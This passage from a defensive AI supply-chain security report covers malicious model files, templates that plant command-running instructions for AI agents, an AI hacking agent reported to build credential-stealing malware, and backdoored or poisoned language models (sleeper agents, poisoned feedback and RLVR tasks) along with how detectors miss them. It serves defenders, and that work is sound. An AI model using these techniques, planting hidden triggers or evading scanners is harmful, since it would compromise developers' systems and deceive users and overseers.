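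The best-known danger is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loader follows to rebuild an object. An instruction can make Python import and call almost any function, because some complicated objects need that. An attacker can add a call that starts a program while the file is loading. The rest of the file can be a working model, so the user may notice nothing. PyTorch, a popular library for building models, uses pickle, but its weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6, accepts only tensors and simple data types.

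An attacker can also put malicious code in the Python files that come with a model. Developers who design a new architecture often publish its code with the weights. A configuration file names the code files, and Hugging Face's Transformers library runs them if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. The attacker doesn't need a flaw in any file format, because the user has agreed to run the publisher's code.

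Chat templates are written in Jinja, a small language. A malicious template may be able to run commands on a server that renders it without restrictions. Most software for running models restricts templates, but even a restricted template can add text to a conversation that the user never sees. Fine-tuning software often uses the same template to format training examples, so the added text could end up in every example. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) points out that developers routinely verify weights but protect templates and configuration files poorly.

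Safetensors, Hugging Face's alternative to the pickle format, holds only tensors and their names, types and sizes, with no instructions for the loader to follow. The loader also rejects a file unless the listed tensors fill it exactly, so a program cannot be added at the end.

Safetensors does not secure the other files in the download. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that safetensors models keep their chat templates in separate files, which an attacker can still alter. The architecture code also has to be obtained separately, and the weights may contain a backdoor. Safetensors is still a large improvement for a firm that uses a standard architecture, because the code then comes from a well-known library rather than from the uploader.

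### Flaws in formats that were supposed to be safe

Some formats describe a complete model in JSON, a plain-text data format, and their developers present this as safer than pickle. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They reviewed five popular machine learning frameworks and five model hubs, then studied the source code of Keras and Skops, the two tools that promised to load complete models securely. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run code of the attacker's choice.

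A Keras file lists the parts of a model by name, and the loader finds and builds each part. The loader barely checked what the names referred to, so a file could list a Python function that starts programs as if it were a layer of the network. This worked even in Keras's "safe mode". The Keras developers then allowed only names from a short list of trusted modules, but researchers got around this with functions inside Keras itself, including one that turns safe mode off. They also found that safe mode had no effect on files in an older Keras format, and that Keras didn't warn users about this.

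Before loading a file, Skops lists the unfamiliar types in it and asks the user for approval. Two of its flaws arose because the loader checked one part of an entry but used another, so a dangerous function could appear on the list under a harmless name.

The developers have fixed all six flaws, but many people still install old versions of Keras, and releases from 2023 had more downloads than most newer ones. In an exchange about the Keras flaws, Google's security team told the researchers, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code."

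Loaders that rebuild Python objects can run code from a model file, but some formats are much more limited. ONNX, for example, allows only a fixed set of mathematical operations unless the user adds more, which makes it hard to run arbitrary code. ONNX is also much less suitable for further training, so a firm that wants to fine-tune a model would probably not choose it.

Several weeks after the flaws became public, the team uploaded working exploits to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, to test the scanners there. They also uploaded ordinary Keras models for comparison. Hugging Face combines the results of several scanners and shows users the most severe.

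| File uploaded | Harmful? | Label shown to users |
|---|---|---|
| Keras file that names an unsafe function | Yes | Unsafe |
| Keras file that misuses Keras's own functions | Yes | None, because one scanner never finished |
| Older Keras format with malicious code inside | Yes | Unsafe |
| Two Skops files with disguised functions | Yes | Safe |
| Pickle file that Skops opened without its usual checks | Yes | Unsafe |
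| Keras models with harmless custom code | No | Unsafe |
| Keras models without custom code | No | Safe |

None of the scanners supported the Skops format, so "Safe" meant only that they had found nothing in a file they could not properly check. That label is worse than no label, because it gives users a reason to stop worrying.

The team's survey suggests that such labels reassure people. Among 53 respondents who had loaded or shared models, 44 worried about malicious code when they saw a Keras script with safe mode off, but only eight worried when it was on. Thirty-nine of the 53 said they would be more comfortable if a model came from a hub such as Hugging Face. The survey was small, and the team recruited people through social media and professional contacts, so these proportions may not hold for practitioners in general.

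### Flagged models in use

A dangerous file does no harm until someone loads it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) looked for uses of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged. It found 3,757 of them (22.1%) mentioned in public code in 5,040 GitHub repositories. It also found 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face that referred to flagged models.

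A flagged model may be harmless. The flagged model mentioned most often is a test model from Hugging Face, which developers mainly use in automated checks. Others are probably ordinary models in a format that could carry malicious code.

Nguyen and colleagues also found 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones, and 43 of the 419 were flagged themselves. They treat this as a sign that the danger can spread through fine-tuning. A malicious instruction in a pickle file would not usually spread this way, because fine-tuning software normally writes a new file from the weights in memory. The person most at risk is whoever did the fine-tuning, because they had to load the original file.

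The study then examined how programs loaded some of these models. It found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to the reported danger, and judged 553 of them unsafe. That figure is probably too high, because it includes programs that only left out a safety setting, and recent versions of PyTorch and Keras turn their main safety settings on by default. The 48 places where developers had explicitly turned on trust_remote_code are more worrying, since a newer version of the library would not protect them. The study also found no sign, in the recurring coding patterns it extracted, that developers had checked where a model came from or whether its files had changed.

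### Two cases from November 2026

On 26 November, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious models, which together had 2,428 downloads by the next day. All five used GGUF, a single-file format popular for running models on personal computers.

Two of the models, from one account, had a Windows program attached after the weights. Software that runs GGUF files reads only the parts listed at the start of the file, so it ignored the program and the models worked normally. The attacker uploaded the models with harmless chat templates and replaced the templates a few days later. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the hidden program. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

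The other three models came from a second account and targeted AI agents. When a common phrase appeared in a user's message, the template added a fake instruction to download and run a script.

Loading any of these files was harmless in itself. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the attacks worked only if a user copied the command or had given an agent permission to run commands. It also reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alerts.

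Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 29 November that one of the files was still available from Ollama, another source of models, where it had 173 downloads.

The second case is closer to what a training team might encounter, because its targets were servers that load models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that on 24 November the software security company JFrog found a fake Llama model that stole credentials. The attack used three routes at once: custom Python code, two malicious pickle files and a template designed to escape its restrictions. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block the pickles and the template, so on an up-to-date machine the attack worked only if the user turned on trust_remote_code.

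JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model. The agent was ARTEX, a hacking system running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and directed by someone JFrog could not identify. Earlier that month, Ofonagoro (2026) had reported in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* that other criminals were using the same system. This time, the agent tested the malicious model on its own machine 14 seconds after uploading it, which published the agent's own access key and database password.

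Five hours later, the same account uploaded another model, which had no weights. Its malicious code was in the Python files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The company disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of real victims.

### How much comfort to take from five

Five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. Out of the 226,310 GGUF repositories that Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, it is about one in 45,000. Neither rate is reassuring, because people search for particular things rather than choosing models at random, and these attackers advertised "uncensored" models to attract them.

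The checks that Malspark describes cover chat templates and data hidden after the weights, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that use pickles or custom Python code. The scan also could not count models that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the 13 repositories from two days earlier. Digregorio and colleagues cite another search that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring, and a Protect AI count of 51,700 models with "unsafe or suspicious" issues. Protect AI's count is much larger mainly because it includes files that are only potentially dangerous.

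Download counts are an equally poor guide to the harm. Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 "victims" in the title but acknowledges in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Some users had downloaded the files before the attacker added the malicious templates, and many others presumably never ran the command. Attackers may also inflate the counts to make a model look popular. Claw Times reports that HiddenLayer, a security company, suspected this had happened with a fake OpenAI repository that had 244,000 downloads.

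For a firm that trains models, what a single bad download could reach matters more. The code in the fake Llama model would have had almost nothing to steal on an empty test machine, but a training server might have held passwords for the firm's data storage and cloud accounts. Compromising one such server would be enough for a serious intrusion.

### Why isolation matters more than a clean scan

Most model scanners are static, which means they examine a file without running it. A pickle scanner, for example, lists the functions that the file would import and compares them with lists of known safe or dangerous ones. This is quick, takes little compute, and catches careless attacks and copies of old ones. But each file format and type of attack needs its own rule, so scanners tend to miss new techniques, unfamiliar formats and code stored in a neighbouring file. Stricter rules produce more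 false alarms, and users who see "Unsafe" on harmless models may learn to ignore it.

A scan also covers only the version scanned. The two models with the hidden Windows program had harmless templates until 26 November, so anyone who checked only the template on the 25th would have approved them. Trainers should download a specific version of a repository and repeat the checks before moving to a newer one.

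*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) proposes monitoring what a model does to the computer while it loads, runs and trains. A model normally needs only a few kinds of access to files and other system resources, so any other access is suspicious. In tests on 77,974 real models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from an earlier study, the method raised no false alarms and missed no attacks. It could catch previously undescribed attacks, but it would miss a file that stays inactive during the test, and it would not flag a model that only prints a dangerous command for the user to copy.

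Isolation does not depend on recognising the attack. The hospital firm could open its base model as it would an outside dataset, in an offline sandbox with no credentials, then save the weights as safetensors and wipe the sandbox. It would copy only the new weights file and a template and configuration that someone had read to the training server. The server would use architecture code from a standard library, with trust_remote_code off.

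As with datasets, the sandbox should have no connection, even to the hub. The fake Llama model sent stolen data to a Hugging Face repository, and *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes another attacker who stored stolen data in private datasets there.

This arrangement is harder if a model needs its own Python code, because that code has to run on the training server, next to the data. The firm would then have to read the code and keep its own copy of the approved version. It should also block the server's outgoing connections during training, because a reviewer may miss something. A small firm would probably find it easier to choose a base model with a standard architecture.

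## Hidden behaviour in third-party pretrained weights

Isolation and safetensors can keep a publisher's code off the hospital software firm's training server, but the model may still have learned to do something harmful. A file scan cannot detect this, because a backdoor in the weights is stored as numbers, like the rest of the model.

In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion weights to steal a secret whenever it has a tool for running commands. Training took about three hours on one Apple computer. The model behaves normally in a plain chat, so a developer who tests it there before connecting any tools would notice nothing. The model stole the secret in all 20 trials that included instructions forbidding the behaviour.

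A developer who fine-tunes a model with hidden behaviour inherits that behaviour along with the model's useful abilities. Hidden behaviour can also arise without an attacker. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can pick up shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass, that someone could exploit like a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) treats censorship of political topics as the same kind of problem, because it too appears only under narrow conditions.

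### BadNets

Researchers have known since at least 2017 that backdoors can pass from one model to another. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues trained networks to recognise US traffic signs after adding stickers to some of the training pictures and changing their labels. The networks read more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed limit signs, but were about as accurate as a clean network on signs without stickers.

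The team then acted as a user who downloads a US network and adapts it to Swedish signs using only clean pictures. As is common practice, they kept the layers that detect visual features and retrained the final layers from scratch. In this test the sticker was meant to cause any wrong answer, so low accuracy on signs with stickers means the attack worked.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with a sticker |
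|---|---|---|
| US network with a backdoor | 86.4% | 1.3% |
| Swedish network from a clean US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Swedish network from the backdoored one | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The same, backdoor strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| The same, backdoor strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor survived but was much weaker. An attacker could restore some of its strength before publishing the network by scaling up the input weights of the neurons that respond to the sticker. This also made the Swedish network worse at its ordinary task, so a user who compared several base models would probably have rejected the version with the strongest backdoor.

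Gu and colleagues also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of pretrained networks. They found 22 listings with no checksum. One well-liked model had a checksum that didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments on it mentioned the mismatch.

### When a backdoor survives

The Swedish network kept its backdoor partly because retraining did not change the layers that contained it. Adapters such as LoRA also leave the base model's weights unchanged, because the developer trains only a small set of added weights. A backdoor in the base model therefore remains, though the adapter may happen to counteract it.

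Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but it doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Training on clean data nearly eliminated a backdoor that Souly and colleagues had planted, but the file-path backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* stayed as strong as before. A developer therefore can't know which result to expect.

Adapters can carry backdoors too, and Haryati and Zychlinski built their backdoor as a LoRA adapter. They cite work by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which backdoored adapters spread as people merged and re-uploaded them. Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, so anyone who downloads the result depends on the publishers of all the models that went into it.

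Low precision does not protect against backdoors either. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models whose original weights were stored with four or eight bits each. Quantisation can also activate an attack that was dormant at full precision. Fine-tuning can do the same, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), which cites a study by Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) in which fine-tuning is the trigger. A developer who tests such a base model only before fine-tuning it may therefore miss the attack.

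The best-known evidence on whether safety training removes hidden behaviour is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year and safe code otherwise. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke misbehaviour, made it harder to detect.

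Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors deliberately and had full control of the training, so their result is better evidence of what a malicious publisher could do than of what an outsider who controls only a website could do. More recent work hasn't overturned this result. *From Poisoned to Aware*, from a 2026 machine learning conference, also reports that existing safety training largely fails against backdoors. As a remedy, it proposes further training that teaches the poisoned model to infer and output its own trigger.

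### Base models that record fine-tuning data

A 2024 paper by Feng and Tramèr, cited by Haryati and Zychlinski, showed that an attacker can also use a corrupted pretrained model to steal the data on which other people later fine-tune it.

This is possible because of how training changes weights. Suppose one unit in the network receives the signals *x* from an example. In the simplest kind of training, its weights *w* change by

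Δ*w* = −*ηδx*,

where *η* is the learning rate and *δ* measures how the unit's output affected the error. The change is a scaled copy of *x*. An attacker can set up a unit so that very few examples activate it and the first one to do so switches it off. The copy then stays in the weights for the rest of training, and anyone who has both the original and the fine-tuned weights can recover it by subtraction. Large batches may blur the copy, since several examples can activate the unit in the same step.

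An offline training server does not prevent this, because the data leaves inside the finished model. The hospital firm plans to install its model on hospitals' own computers, so one hospital could receive fragments of another's patient notes. Removing names before fine-tuning would limit the harm, but a detailed medical history can identify a person without a name.

### Backdoors that no test can find

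In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who trains a classifier for a customer can plant a backdoor that no practical test can detect.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first describes a backdoor that uses digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature, but nobody without the signer's secret key can forge one in a reasonable time. A dishonest trainer builds a signature check into the model. If one part of the input contains a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise, it behaves like an honestly trained model. A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference. This works for every kind of model, but a tester who can read the weights might notice the check.

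The second result covers testers who have the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to a narrower class of models, those that learn how to combine randomly chosen features. The dishonest trainer uses the customer's data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one.

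Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is true of catching every possible backdoor, but a detector could still find the cruder ones that most attackers would plant. Their second proof also doesn't cover the networks behind today's language models.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that attackers who can only poison data cannot hide a trigger this well. A model trained on poisoned examples learns a rule for recognising the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples of inputs with and without the trigger can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's model can't learn it either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that both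 worked for the attacker and evaded the defender's detection.

The proof is of limited help with downloaded models, because a firm that has just downloaded one has no examples of the trigger and would probably get some only after an attack. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, as a malicious publisher could. It is most useful to a developer who already has evidence of poisoned data and wants to identify the exact trigger.

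Another response is to remove any backdoor without finding it or even learning whether it exists. Suppose the correct answer *f*(*x*) is known to be a linear function of the input, so that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) for any *r*. The user picks a random *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and *r* instead of *x*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If *r* is random enough, neither question contains the attacker's trigger, and the result is correct as long as the model is right about most random inputs. No such simple rule connects a doctor's notes to a good discharge summary, so this method can't be used for that task.

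The available methods for removing hidden behaviour from language models are experimental. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal signals and trains it to behave well anyway. In the models tested, this improved removal without anyone knowing the trigger. But Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved, because defenders can't be sure that nothing remains.

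### What TrojAI's detectors found

Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020 and produced some of the most careful measurements of backdoor detection. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

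The teams settled on two approaches. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models if the detector can learn from a reference set of similar models, some clean and some backdoored. It performs much worse on larger models, and a firm that downloads a large language model is unlikely to have a suitable reference set.

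Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. For an image classifier, the search starts with an arbitrary patch and repeatedly adjusts it to push pictures towards some wrong label. If a very small patch is enough for one label, the model probably has a backdoor. Words can't be adjusted gradually, so one text detector, PICCOLO, replaces the unknown word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary and adjusts those probabilities.

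BAIT, a detector for language models, searches for the attacker's chosen response instead. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the model continues with the same words, and with unusual confidence, across many unrelated prompts.

These are some of the AUC scores that the three main trigger inversion teams achieved:

| Type of model | Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
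|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of text | April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Question answering | September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Network traffic | February 2024 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The perfect scores for language models are less impressive than they look because every backdoor in that round had a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and worked at least 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to guessing. In a similar test on question-answering models, the typical AUC fell by less than 0.05, so unreliable backdoors are not always harder to find. An attacker whose model has many users may be satisfied with a backdoor that works only occasionally.

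The programme also tested no language models with more than about 7 billion weights. Reese and colleagues say that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and newer triggers are subtler. This seems to conflict with the perfect score in the same report, but the narrowness of the test explains most of the difference.

How well detectors worked often depended on details such as the learning rate used to plant the backdoor. They also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned natural shortcuts. These alarms may still be useful to a user, since an attacker could exploit the shortcuts.

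### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a backdoor scanner for language models that needs the weights, but not a reference set or knowledge of the trigger. It relies on backdoored models tending to memorise the training examples used to implant the backdoor.

The scanner prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. The model often continues with pieces of its fine-tuning data, especially poisoned examples. After 510 attempts with different settings, the scanner collects the strings that recur and puts each candidate before a few ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the question, give more predictable output and depart from its usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten candidates that best fit this pattern and checks whether any sharply changes the model's behaviour.

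Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so a search doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest models tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase, and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and Microsoft had planted all but two of the backdoors. The five fixed-phrase models it missed got scores close to zero, so a user would have had no reason to suspect them.

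Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. The false-alarm rate matters if backdoors are rare. Suppose a hub scans 10,000 models and ten have backdoors of the kind tested. The scanner would find about nine of them, but with a false-alarm rate of 1% it would also flag about 100 clean models.

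For the last step, the user also needs some idea of what to look for. To detect insecure code, the scanner used a program that counts security flaws. Detecting a backdoor that makes a model omit penicillin allergies would require a different measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that varied outputs are harder to detect than fixed ones, and that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

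Microsoft's comparison with BAIT also shows how much results depend on the test. BAIT's developers reported an average AUC of 0.98. On Microsoft's models, BAIT found 77% of the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and 43% in a smaller Qwen model, while Microsoft's scanner found 83% and 67%. An AUC isn't directly comparable with a detection rate, and each team's method did best on that team's own test.

### Unfamiliar triggers and adaptive attackers

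A trigger can also be a kind of meaning, such as distress in a user's message, rather than a specific string. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak signs of memorised poisoned data. Their own method trains a second model, which they assume to be clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal signals on ordinary prompts. The two models should then differ most on prompts close to the trigger, because the second model never learned to imitate the suspect model on those prompts.

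The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by this disagreement. The rankings were scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the score was 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a reconstruction of one of the *Sleeper Agents* models, whose trigger is an arbitrary string, the score was only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The method produces a list of suspicious prompts, so an auditor still has to investigate them and decide whether the model has a backdoor.

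Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed they knew the backdoor's behaviour and looked for triggers based on meaning. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining that makes it switch from English to French. Tests of the model's internal signals still classify the text as English through most of the network, so a monitor checking for French would detect nothing until the final layers.

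Attackers can also adapt to a known detector. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. It recovered nothing in 16 cases where the attacker knew which layers it examined and disguised them. In the eight models where the disguise was random noise, the backdoor worked as well as before. A detection rate measured on undisguised backdoors is therefore a poor guide to whether the detector would catch a publisher who tries to evade it.

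### Choosing a base model

Since a clean scan is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, the hospital firm should put more effort into choosing its base model. A well-known publisher has a reputation to lose, so it is less likely to plant a backdoor. But someone else may have poisoned the web data it trained on, and the publisher's reputation does little to reduce that risk.

The publisher should also say which model it started from. Nguyen and colleagues traced fine-tuned models on Hugging Face through tags in which uploaders name the base model. If a publisher omits the tag, the firm doesn't know whose weights it is running, so it can't tell whether a warning about another model applies to its own or whether two candidate models are independent.

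The firm can use one base model to check another if the two come from unrelated developers. It could fine-tune both on the same notes, run them on a sample of real cases, and have clinicians read the summaries that disagree about drugs or allergies. To escape notice, an attacker would have to make both models fail in the same way. The firm wouldn't need to guess the trigger, because it would appear in the real notes if an attacker used it. The drawbacks are the cost of a second model and the many harmless disagreements that clinicians would have to read.

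The firm should also limit what its model can do. A program that drafts summaries does not need to run commands or reach the internet, and without those abilities a backdoor cannot steal passwords. A narrow task is also easier to test thoroughly. The firm should test the final model in the same software that hospitals will use. The tests should include notes with future dates, because a backdoor triggered by a certain year would otherwise go undetected until that year.

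## Annotators, data vendors and reinforcement learning environments

Even a carefully chosen base model can learn something harmful from the people who write its examples, rate its answers and build the tasks it trains on. Large AI laboratories often buy human data from vendors whose workers they never meet. One such vendor, Mercor, has a network of more than 5 million experts and has done most of its work for leading AI laboratories, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026).

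Vendors also sell reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model learns by trial and reward and a program scores its attempts. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on. A single company can therefore supply the example answers, the ratings and the practice tasks for the same model.

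### What each party sees and can change

Typically, the laboratory writes instructions and the vendor recruits people to follow them. The vendor may pass some of the work to a subcontractor with its own workers.

| Party | What it sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | All delivered data and the training run | Which data the model trains on, and how often |
| Vendor | Several clients' instructions, all finished work, the experts' identities | Any example or rating, the choice of workers, the results of its own checks |
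| Subcontractor | Its part of the project | The examples its workers handle, and the choice of those workers |
| Expert | The instructions and one task at a time | Their own prompts, answers and ratings |

The vendor has the most power to do damage without the laboratory noticing, because it handles both the work and the evidence of the work's quality. It may also serve the laboratory's competitors, so an attacker who gets into one vendor may reach several rival laboratories. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that laboratories and other businesses draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure. The company also hopes to win Chinese AI developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

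A vendor may deliver bad data because it is malicious, compromised or careless, and the customer has to respond differently in each case. A malicious vendor will falsify its quality reports, so the customer can rely only on checks it runs itself. A compromised vendor is honest but has an intruder in its systems. It will normally help investigate, and if it kept untouched copies of the original work, the customer can compare them with the delivered data. A careless vendor lets tired or unqualified people do the work, or doesn't notice when workers paste in answers from a chatbot. Its mistakes usually affect many examples, so random checks find them fairly easily.

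### Poisoned ratings

Ratings matter because a model can learn from them what people want even when nobody can write it down as a rule. A worker sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

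If A scores two points more than B, the formula gives an 88% chance that a person would choose A. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the workers' choices. Next, the language model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Workers never see most of these answers, so any mistake in the reward model affects far more text than they rated.

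In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted the first backdoor that makes a model comply with any kind of harmful request. The attacker is an annotator who writes harmful prompts, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. They simulated this annotator by altering part of a public set of about 42,500 comparisons.

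Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, was enough to corrupt a reward model with 7 billion weights. When the secret word was present, the share of pairs in which the model scored the safer answer higher fell from 73% to 43%. Without the word, it was as accurate as before.

The final language model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, in models with both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. A rate of 3% was enough if reinforcement learning went through the prompts twice or if the attacker concentrated on one topic, such as murder, though the one-topic backdoor did not extend well to other subjects. One reason is that the attacker no longer controls the answers at this stage, so the language model has to write something harmful by itself before the reward model can reward it.

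Five per cent of 42,500 comparisons is about 2,100. If 50 people shared the work equally, each would handle 2%, so one of them could corrupt the reward model, but it would take three to reach the 5% needed to corrupt the final model. Rando and Tramèr consider 5% probably impractical. They think the rate matters more than how often the model is trained on poisoned prompts, because two passes at 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%. But they didn't vary the dataset's size, so their experiments can't show whether 2,100 poisoned comparisons would still be enough among ten times as many clean ones. Extra clean data gave little protection in experiments by Souly and colleagues, but those used other training methods.

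The attack also depends on the same person writing the prompts and ranking the answers, the developer reusing those prompts for reinforcement learning, and nobody checking the rankings. All three conditions held in the project that produced the public dataset. Searching for harmful prompts would not help detect the attack, since a dataset meant to teach refusal is supposed to contain many of them.

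Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tested an attack that needs no secret word. The attacker wants the model to mention a particular company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. They added 2,000 poisoned pairs to a dataset of 44,000 and 3,500 to one of 349,000. In most of these pairs, the "better" answer was an ordinary good answer that a language model had rewritten to mention the target.

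On the smaller dataset, a clean reward model scored a favourable planted answer above the original good answer 31% of the time, and a poisoned one did so 95% of the time. The increase was smaller on the larger dataset, from 62% to 91%, because the clean reward model already scored the rewritten answers highly. Accuracy on ordinary pairs did not change on either dataset.

The next stage had three rounds. In each round, the language model wrote 32 answers to every prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. In most experiments, a single round doubled how often the model produced what the attacker wanted.

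The attackers here were doing something different from those in Rando and Tramèr's work, so the seemingly opposite results don't necessarily conflict. A worker who can only choose between two answers has less influence than someone who writes the preferred answer, and it is probably much easier to teach a model to praise a soft drink than to ignore its safety training. A developer should therefore worry more about people who can add whole examples than about people who only rank answers.

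Baumgärtner and colleagues found the poisoned pairs hard to detect because they closely resembled the clean ones. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data weakened the attack. Developers cannot use that defence with newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

### Poisoned tasks with an honest checker

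When a program checks the answers, as in Olmo 3's mathematics and code tasks, no worker rates anything, so poisoned ratings are no longer a concern. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, showed that an attacker can still plant a backdoor by adding tasks, without touching the checker. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

The attack works because the checker evaluates only the final answer. The attacker writes tasks on which the model tends to earn the reward when it also complies with a harmful request and miss it when it refuses. The checker works as its developer intended, but over many attempts the model learns that refusing lowers its reward whenever the trigger is present.

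Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned tasks to between 8,000 and 13,000 clean ones. The table shows how often five models gave harmful answers to prompts that contained the trigger, before and after training on mathematics.

| Model | Before training | After clean training | After poisoned training | Benchmark accuracy, clean / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1% / 63.5% |
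| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7% / 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5% / 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3% / 21.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9% / 38.1% |

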